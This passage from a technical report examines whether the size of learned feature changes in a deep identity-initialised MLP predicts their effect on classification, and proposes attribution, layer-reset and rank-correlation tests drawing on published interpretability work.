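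The correlations do not carry over, because a typical layer in Qwen changes its input by half the input's length, while a near-identity layer should change it by a few percent at most. Hard-tanh also keeps every hidden feature between −1 and 1, so none can grow to 100 as in the theorem's construction.

A version of that construction still works in a 100-layer hard-tanh MLP whose weights all stay close to the identity (own construction). Suppose an image has four coordinates that start at $(0, 0.01, 0, 1)$, and the network outputs class A if the first coordinate ends up larger than the second, and class B otherwise. Each of layers 1 to 39 adds 0.025 times the fourth coordinate to the third, which does not affect the decision. Layer 40 adds 0.02 times the second coordinate to the first, a change of 0.0002. Each of the remaining 60 layers multiplies the first coordinate by 1.08, so it ends at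 about 0.020 and the network outputs class A. If layer 40 instead leaves its input unchanged, the first coordinate stays at zero and the network outputs class B.

Every weight in this network is within 0.08 of the corresponding entry in the identity matrix, and no values are clipped. Each of the first 39 layers changes the image 125 times as much as layer 40 does, but has no effect on the decision. So even when every layer is close to the identity, the size of a layer's change is not a reliable guide to its effect on the decision.

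Plain gradient descent starting from the identity would not produce the useless edits of the first 39 layers, because weights into a coordinate that nothing uses receive no gradient. But it will amplify the first coordinate if multiplying it by more than 1 lowers the loss. Amplification therefore seems the more serious of the two problems for the 2021 network (own inference).

### Size and role in plain MLPs

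More direct evidence comes from the MLPs of Lampinen and colleagues, described earlier, which learned an easy fact and a hard fact equally well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the last hidden layer, the easy fact accounted for more than 50% of the variation between inputs and the hard fact for about 5%. Since variance grows with the square of distance, the two possible answers to the easy question lie about three times as far apart as the answers to the hard one (own calculation, assuming that both answers are equally common).

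In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues also changed the features of trained networks. For each fact, they took the difference between the features predicted with the fact present and with it absent, and added multiples of this difference to the last hidden layer. They could reverse the answer about one fact without affecting the other, unless the change was extremely large. The answer about the hard fact reversed with a much smaller change than the answer about the easy one. Changes of equal length in the same layer of a plain MLP therefore had different effects, even though both facts had the same role in the output.

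Some of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. When the networks learned the hard fact first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Facts that were true in only 10% of the training data also took up less of the variation than equally difficult facts that were true in half of it. The imbalance was larger in deeper MLPs and persisted in those with skip connections. It sometimes reversed. MLPs trained with Adam and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) slightly favoured the hard fact, and in one image task residual networks gave the most variation to shape, the hardest property. A simple rule, such as giving harder features more weight, therefore cannot correct for the imbalance.

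The imbalance might look different on a map of change in an identity-initialised MLP (own inference). The easy fact was the value of a single input entry. A network that starts from the identity already carries this entry to every layer, and the readout weights can use it directly. The easy fact could then need no feature change, while the hard fact would require edits. In that case, the map would omit the easy fact even though it determines one of the answers.

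In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) examine how loosely features and function can be connected. They derive a formula for all the weights that give a two-layer linear network $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$ the lowest possible training error. Reordering the hidden units, described earlier, is a special case of replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, which leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix $Q$. The hidden features can also contain information irrelevant to the task, as long as $W_2$ gives it zero weight or cancels it out.

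They showed the same freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. After training, they adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images, displayed together, formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. A simpler way to change the features without changing the function is to add hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The image coordinates in the last layer of the 2021 network are such units, since no later layer uses them.

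These are statements about which networks can exist, and training might avoid the strange ones. Good performance on new data does not rule them out, because networks with added units have the same test error as before. Robustness to small random errors in the weights does. For suitably scaled errors, Braun and colleagues show that the expected loss of the linear network grows with

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2,$$

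where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. Unnecessary hidden features increase the first term, because any error in an outgoing weight multiplies the feature to which it applies. The most robust networks have hidden features that reflect the task, up to rotation. In the ReLU experiments, networks with added units also lost accuracy faster than the original ones when the weights became noisy.

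However, robustness would not make the contribution map a reliable measure of effect on the decision (own inference). An identity-initialised network starts with the whole image in its features, most of which is irrelevant to the class. To move towards the most robust solution, it would have to remove the irrelevant part. The map would show this removal as a large change even if the later weights already ignored what was removed, as with the suppressed background described earlier.

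### Equal transmission at the start of training

The best reply to the problem of amplification is dynamical isometry, the condition in which all singular values of the network's Jacobian are near 1. Identity initialization meets this condition for every coordinate that hard-tanh doesn't clip. Before training, any small change to those coordinates at layer 40 is therefore about 1.05 times as long at layer 100, whatever its direction (own calculation). If training preserved dynamical isometry, later layers could not amplify a small edit as in the 100-layer example.

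But equal transmission from image to image does not mean equal effects on the class scores. Before training, the readout weights are zero, so no change to the image affects the scores (own derivation). The differences in effect between pixels arise entirely from training, and the initial singular values contain no information about them. The condition is meant to make deep networks trainable. Pennington and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of passes through the data needed to train deep linear networks with orthogonal starting weights did not depend on depth.

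Dynamical isometry at initialisation also does not guarantee isometry after training. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues, 2018) shows that very wide and deep residual networks can have it at initialisation with any activation function. OLMo's layer 16 suggests how unequal the effects of changes can become in a trained network with skip connections. But OLMo may not have started with dynamical isometry, so this is not clear evidence that a network can lose it during training.

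The amount of inequality that training could introduce depends on how far each layer moves from the identity. The next table shows the limits for a change passing through the 60 layers from 41 to 100, using the stretch defined earlier (the largest singular value of a layer's departure from the identity). The limits do not account for clipping, which could reduce a change to zero (own calculations).

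| Stretch of each layer | Most the change can grow | Least the change can shrink to | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.06 times | 0.94 times | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 times | 0.55 times | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 19 times | 0.05 times | about 400 |

With a stretch of 0.01, two changes of equal length at layer 40 can differ in length by a factor of at most 3.3 at the end, so a change ten times as long as another at layer 40 would still be longer at the end. With a stretch of 0.05, it might not be. These limits apply only to the image coordinates, and depending on the readout weights, the longer change may still have no effect on the decision.

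Confident classification requires changes in some directions to have much larger effects than changes in others. If the images of a shirt and a coat have a cosine of 0.9, and each has 784 pixels of variance 0.29, they are about 6.7 apart. If the network gives the correct class of each image a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the nine wrong classes, the correct score is about 6.8 higher than each of the others, as calculated earlier. The shirt score minus the coat score must therefore change by about 13.6 between the two images, or about 2 per unit of distance (own calculation). Ideally, a change of the same length in the background should not affect this difference. Kubota and colleagues calculated the singular values only for the untrained network, so it is unknown how unequal the effects became after training in the 2021 networks.

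## How to test the claim on a trained network

Only measurements on a trained network can show how strongly each learned change affects its decisions. The procedure and formulas below are this report's own proposals, with the 100-layer Fashion-MNIST network as the example.

For each image, let $c$ be the class with the highest score and $c'$ the class with the second highest. The margin $m = z_c^L - z_{c'}^L$ is the difference between their scores. A change that raises both scores equally does not change the margin, so the margin is a better target than a single class score.

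### The measurements

Begin by subtracting what the untrained network would have done. An untrained layer turns its input $x^{\ell-1}$ into $\phi(\sigma x^{\ell-1})$, so the change that training added at layer $\ell$, and the learned part of the cumulative change, are

$$d^\ell = x^\ell - \phi(\sigma x^{\ell-1}), \qquad u^\ell = x^\ell - \phi(\sigma^\ell x^0).$$

The length of $d^\ell$ ranks the layers, and the entries of $u^\ell$ rank the pixels. These entries form the 2021 map without the faint copy of the image that the scaling leaves.

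Next, project the learned change on the readout weights of the later layers. With $S^\ell = \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L} W_{12}^j$ as before, and $s^\ell$ for its row $c$ minus its row $c'$, the estimated effect on the margin is

$$p^\ell = s^\ell \cdot d^\ell = \lVert s^\ell\rVert\,\lVert d^\ell\rVert\cos\theta.$$

A random direction would give a cosine of about 0.036 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.3 would mean that the layer moves the features toward the decision. This step takes almost no compute, but it treats the later layers as the identity, so it will mislead wherever they amplify or clip the change.

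The third measurement drops that assumption. Let $M_\ell(x)$ be the final margin when the layers after $\ell$ start from the image coordinates $x$ and the actual scores $z^\ell$. The path attribution of pixel $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$a_i^\ell = d_i^\ell \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M_\ell}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\phi(\sigma x^{\ell-1}) + \alpha\, d^\ell\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, one averages the gradient at about ten points along the line. A map at layer 40 requires the sum $A_i^{40} = \sum_{k=1}^{40} a_i^k$, because an attribution that started only at layer 40 would miss the effect of the earlier stages of the change on the running scores.

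Then reset one layer at a time and record the loss of accuracy:

$$R^\ell = \mathrm{acc}(W^1,\dots,W^L) - \mathrm{acc}(W^1,\dots,W^{\ell-1},\,\sigma I,\,W^{\ell+1},\dots,W^L).$$

A full reset removes more than the map displays, because it also deletes the readout block $W_{12}^\ell$, which adds to the scores without altering the image. An image-only reset isolates the edits by setting only $W_{22}^\ell$ to $\sigma I$ and $W_{21}^\ell$ to zero. By completeness, the resulting loss of margin equals $\sum_i a_i^\ell$ exactly, so a mismatch would indicate a programming error or too few points along the line. At layer 100, for example, an image-only reset changes no decision, but a full reset can remove much of the margin.

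Finally, compare the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $D_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and $n$ is the number of items. For layers 1 to 99, the two quantities are the average length of $d^\ell$ and the loss from the image-only reset. For the pixels of one image, they are the sizes of $u_i^{40}$ and $A_i^{40}$. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings of 99 layers typically fall within about 0.1 of zero.

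Kubota and colleagues report none of these five measurements. They subtracted the input instead of the untrained features, and their discriminability index uses the readout weights up to layer $\ell$ instead of the later ones. They did not integrate gradients, reset layers or compare rankings of change with rankings of effect.

### What would support the claim, and what would refute it

The coarsest experiment applies the image-only reset to all 100 layers at once, so that every readout block receives an unedited image. If the training accuracy stays at 1.0, the claim fails for that network, because the network can classify the training images without the edits that the map displays.

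A collapse in accuracy is harder to interpret. The edits may matter, or the readout blocks may fail because they were trained on edited images. One can retrain $W_{11}$ and $W_{12}$ while keeping the image blocks fixed. If the network regains full accuracy, the task did not require the edits, though the original network may still have used them.

Even if the edits matter as a whole, the map has to rank them correctly. A high rank correlation would support this only if it exceeded the correlation from a simple baseline. For layers, the baseline is depth. The size of a change and its effect may both decline towards the output, so they could correlate even if the change gave no information about a layer beyond its position. For pixels, the baseline is the distance of each pixel's value from the background value. Changes and attributions could both be concentrated on the garment just because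 little varies around it.

The pixel ranking also allows a direct check. One can reset the 78 pixels (a tenth of the image) with the largest learned changes at layer 40 to their untrained values, run the remaining layers, and compare the drop in margin with the drop from resetting 78 random pixels. This check measures only the effect from layer 40 onward.

A standard fixed before the test might require a median pixel correlation of at least 0.7, a clear lead over the rival, and a larger loss of margin from the top 78 pixels on most images. A correlation near zero, or no better than the rival's, would refute the claim that the brightest parts of the map matter most. The cut-off of 0.7 is arbitrary, and a result of 0.5 would be inconclusive. The signs need a separate check because, if many of the largest changes have negative attributions, the map shows influence on the decision but not support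 for the chosen class.

### Two controls

One control is to train an identical network on the same images with randomly shuffled labels until it fits them. Its edits can't reflect what a shirt looks like, because its labels are unrelated to what the images show. If its maps also emphasise shoulders and sleeves, that emphasis in the 2021 example is no evidence that the network had learned to recognise shirts. A high correlation between change and attribution in the control would not count against the claim, since edits that help the network memorise an image do contribute to its decision on that image. Resets of this network have to use training images, because its accuracy on new ones is already at chance.

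The ranking of layers may differ less between the two networks than one would expect. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) rewound single layers to earlier stages of training and compared the effect on clean and mislabelled images. Memorisation was spread over several layers, which were similar to the layers that mattered for clean images. In *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks*, Binder (2023) warns against treating tests that randomise a model's weights to see whether its explanations change as the main criterion for keeping or discarding a method. Shuffling labels is a different operation, but it should not decide the matter alone either.

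The other control is to repeat every measurement on both training and test images. A pixel correlation of 0.8 on training images and 0.2 on test images would mean that the map describes mainly decisions the network has memorised. Kubota and colleagues plotted accuracy separately for the two sets, but they did not compare the maps or the index between them, and they did not train a network on random labels.

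One network of each kind is also too few. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) compares fifty ResNet-50 models trained on the same images and finds that the training method determines which layers matter. A test of the 2021 claim should therefore cover several optimisers and random seeds.

### Experiments that reset layers

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) ran the closest experiment on plain MLPs in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*. They trained a network, replaced the weights of only one layer, and measured the test error without retraining. The replacements were either the layer's own initial random weights (re-initialisation) or new random weights from the same distribution (re-randomisation).

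The first MLP tested had three hidden ReLU layers of 256 units and a final linear layer, and it classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Replacing any layer's trained weights with fresh random ones reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to the random weights it had before training did little harm, except in the first layer, which proved critical. A likely reason for the difference (own inference) is that the trained matrix still contains the original random weights, and the neighbouring layers have adapted to that matrix.

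An identity start removes the distinction, because drawing the starting weights again gives the same $\sigma I$.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each layer's weights had moved during training, both on average and in the single most changed weight. In the digit MLP, neither distance obviously correlated with robustness to a reset. Results were more mixed in convolutional networks. In VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10, the layers that were robust to a reset had moved less on average, although some contained large individual changes. ResNet-50 showed a weak correlation in the same direction, which became unclear with weight decay and batch normalisation (rescaling each layer's features during training). These results test the 2021 claim only indirectly because they measure changes in weights rather than features. They do count against assuming that the layers training changed most are the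 most important to the network.

Over five runs per setting, the upper layers of MLPs became more robust to resetting as the layers grew wider, though the trend was weaker on CIFAR-10, a harder task, than on digits. The 2021 networks are wide by this standard, with 794 or 3,082 units per layer, so many of their layers might also be robust to resetting.

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, turned the reset into a gradual one. A module is a single weight matrix or convolution, and they moved its weights along the straight line between the start and the end of training,

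$$\theta_i^\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_i^0 + \alpha\,\theta_i^F.$$

In a ResNet-18, the errors rose steadily as a module's weights were moved back toward their initial values, but much more for some modules than for others. Training loss, training error and test error showed similar trends. The layer ranking may therefore be the same on training and test images even if the maps of single images are not (own inference).

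Their measure of criticality also asks how much random noise the module tolerates along the way:

$$\mu_i = \min_{0\le\alpha,\tau\le 1}\left\{\frac{\alpha^2\lVert\theta_i^F-\theta_i^0\rVert_F^2}{\tau^2} : \text{expected training error} \le \epsilon\right\},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose that two modules have each moved a distance of 1 (own example). One can go back to $\alpha = 0.1$ with noise of 0.1, which gives a criticality of 1. The other can go back only to $\alpha = 0.8$ with noise of 0.05, which gives 256. Distance alone would rank them equal, and in the ResNet-18 the largest singular value of the weight change did not in fact separate critical modules from the rest. Nor did the singular values of the weights themselves. The same patterns appeared with another optimiser and another random start, but Chatterji and colleagues did not test an identity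 start.

Which layers are critical also depends on the starting point. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) reset layers of fine-tuned models to their state before fine-tuning. The convolutional networks were least robust at the final layers and some intermediate layers, whereas the sensitive layers in the VGG networks of Zhang and colleagues were near the input. No published result therefore predicts where the critical layers of an identity-initialised MLP would be.

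*NFT-K* (Alemohammad, Babaei and colleagues, 2021) builds the measurement into the network instead. Every layer of an MLP makes its own class prediction, and the network adds these up with a learned weight for each pair of layer and class. In a ten-layer digit classifier, 53% of these weights were zero, and the score for the digit 2 used only the first layer's prediction. Test accuracy was 97.25%, against 96.89% for an ordinary MLP, but with twenty layers it was 95.23%, against 97.22%. The running scores of the 2021 network are a similar idea. A layer with a zero weight can still be necessary, because later layers with nonzero weights receive their features through it (own observation).

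### Where resets mislead

Resetting a layer gives the later layers inputs that did not occur in training. In an example constructed for this report, layer 40 adds a tenth of pixel 5 to pixel 6, layer 41 subtracts it again, and the readout block of layer 41 gives pixel 6 no weight. Together the two edits have no effect on the decision. Resetting layer 40 alone leaves pixel 6 too low by a tenth of pixel 5 for the remaining 59 layers. Accuracy may then drop, which would make layer 40 look important even though it contributes nothing to the decision.

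An identity start should make this problem milder, since a reset undoes only a small edit. The gradual reset can check for the problem by replacing $W^\ell$ with $(1-\alpha)\sigma I + \alpha W^\ell$ and lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 (own suggestion). If the margin falls in proportion, this suggests that the later layers respond to the altered input much as they would to a normal one. A sudden drop suggests that they are operating outside their usual range.

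Redundancy causes the opposite error. In an MLP with five hidden layers of 256 units, Zhang and colleagues could reset any single layer above the first without much harm, but resetting all of these layers together ruined the classifier. Resetting only every other layer did much less harm, so about half the layers could be jointly robust. Similarly, vision transformers survive the removal of almost any single layer (Bhojanapalli, 2021, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*), yet their later layers, whose activations are highly correlated with one another, play an important part in classification.

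A network may also work without certain layers if it is trained without them. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets with many residual blocks either frozen at their random starting weights or left out. The table gives the test errors in percent. The third column is the average error after resetting one block of the fully trained network.

| Network and data | Full network | One block reset | Blocks frozen | Blocks missing |
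|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

ResNet-50 did worse with frozen blocks than with those blocks removed, including on ImageNet (44.36% error against 41.50%). But ResNet-152 did clearly better on ImageNet with the frozen blocks than without them, although they were untrained. A small loss of accuracy after resetting a block therefore shows that its training mattered little, but doesn't prove that the block does nothing. In the 2021 network, a frozen layer would be an identity layer, so freezing it would be almost the same as removing it (own inference).

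The effect of resetting a single layer is harder to measure reliably in a deep network. If a reset changes 30 of 10,000 test images from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the net loss is 10 images, with a standard error of about 7 (own calculation). A ranking of a hundred layers by losses of that size would mostly reflect noise. The average loss of margin is a finer measure, and one can also reset ten neighbouring layers at a time.

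The test takes little computing time. On hardware that performs ten trillion operations per second, resetting each of the 100 layers in turn and classifying 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images would take about 13 seconds (own estimate, like the other times for this network). Doing the same for all 4,950 pairs of layers would take about ten minutes. Testing pairs is worthwhile because it reveals both redundancy and cancellation. Resetting two redundant layers together lowers accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses, while resetting two layers that cancel each other lowers it by less.

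### Contributions and activations in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the attribution step. They used integrated gradients with ten steps to compute the contribution of hidden units in ResNet-50 to the highest class score, for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then summed the contributions over each channel and compared the sums with the channel's activations, meaning the values of its features.

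This is a convolutional network with skip connections, and the experiment compares activations rather than changes between layers. But an activation is a change from a baseline of zero, so the experiment tests something similar: how much the results change when the gradient is included (own observation).

It altered a good deal. At every layer examined, contributions were sparser than activations, so a few channels accounted for more of the total, and their sparsity grew with depth. Sparsity here means the Hoyer index, which for $n$ values is

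$$H(c) = \frac{\sqrt n - \lVert c\rVert_1/\lVert c\rVert_2}{\sqrt n - 1}.$$

The sparsity index is 0 if all values have equal size and 1 if only one differs from zero. Greater sparsity does not by itself refute the 2021 claim. Under the square rule derived earlier for a single gradient step, a pixel's contribution is proportional to the square of its change, so ranking the pixels by the size of either gives the same order. The index would still differ, at about 0.21 for 784 normally distributed changes and about 0.44 for their squares (own calculation).

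Melander and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each image by a few recurring patterns, separately on the contributions and the activations. They correlated the strength of each pattern with whether an image belonged to a given class. Patterns of contributions correlated more strongly with class membership than patterns of activations did, particularly in the middle layers.

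Removing channels tested whether these patterns mattered. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching contribution patterns, greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on the others. Contributions were also a better guide than activations to which channels mattered. Across classes, destroying recognition took fewer removals when channels were chosen by contribution than when they were chosen by activation.

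In a vision transformer, activation patterns in the features that pass from block to block correlated with the classes better than contribution patterns did. But in the deeper half of the network, removing the channels in the activation patterns hurt other classes more than the class they matched. Features can therefore carry clear class information without supporting the decision, which is a reason not to rely on the discriminability index. The removal test was small, with six trials per layer, ten target classes per trial and ten images per class.

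### The baseline and the cost of path attribution

A path attribution depends on where the path starts. Suppose that a pixel would be 0.50 after an untrained layer and is 0.55 after the trained one, and that each unit increase in the pixel raises the margin by 2 (own example). Starting from the untrained value, the attribution is $2 \times 0.05 = 0.1$. Starting from zero, it is $2 \times 0.55 = 1.1$, most of which comes from the original pixel, which training did not change. The untrained value is therefore the right baseline for testing the contribution map, while zero is suitable for measuring how much the feature matters altogether.

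Like resets, path attribution with the untrained baseline does not detect redundancy. If either of two layers would be enough without the other, each layer's attributions sum to zero, though individual pixels may still receive large positive and negative values that cancel.

The measurements take a moderate amount of computing time. Melander and colleagues processed 50,000 images through 16 layers of ResNet-50 in 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, or in 1.3 hours with a simpler product of activation and gradient. With ten points per path, measuring 99 layers of the 2021 network on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images would take about two minutes on the hardware assumed above. The same number of CIFAR-10 images would take about half an hour. Training the extra networks for the controls would take far longer than the measurements.
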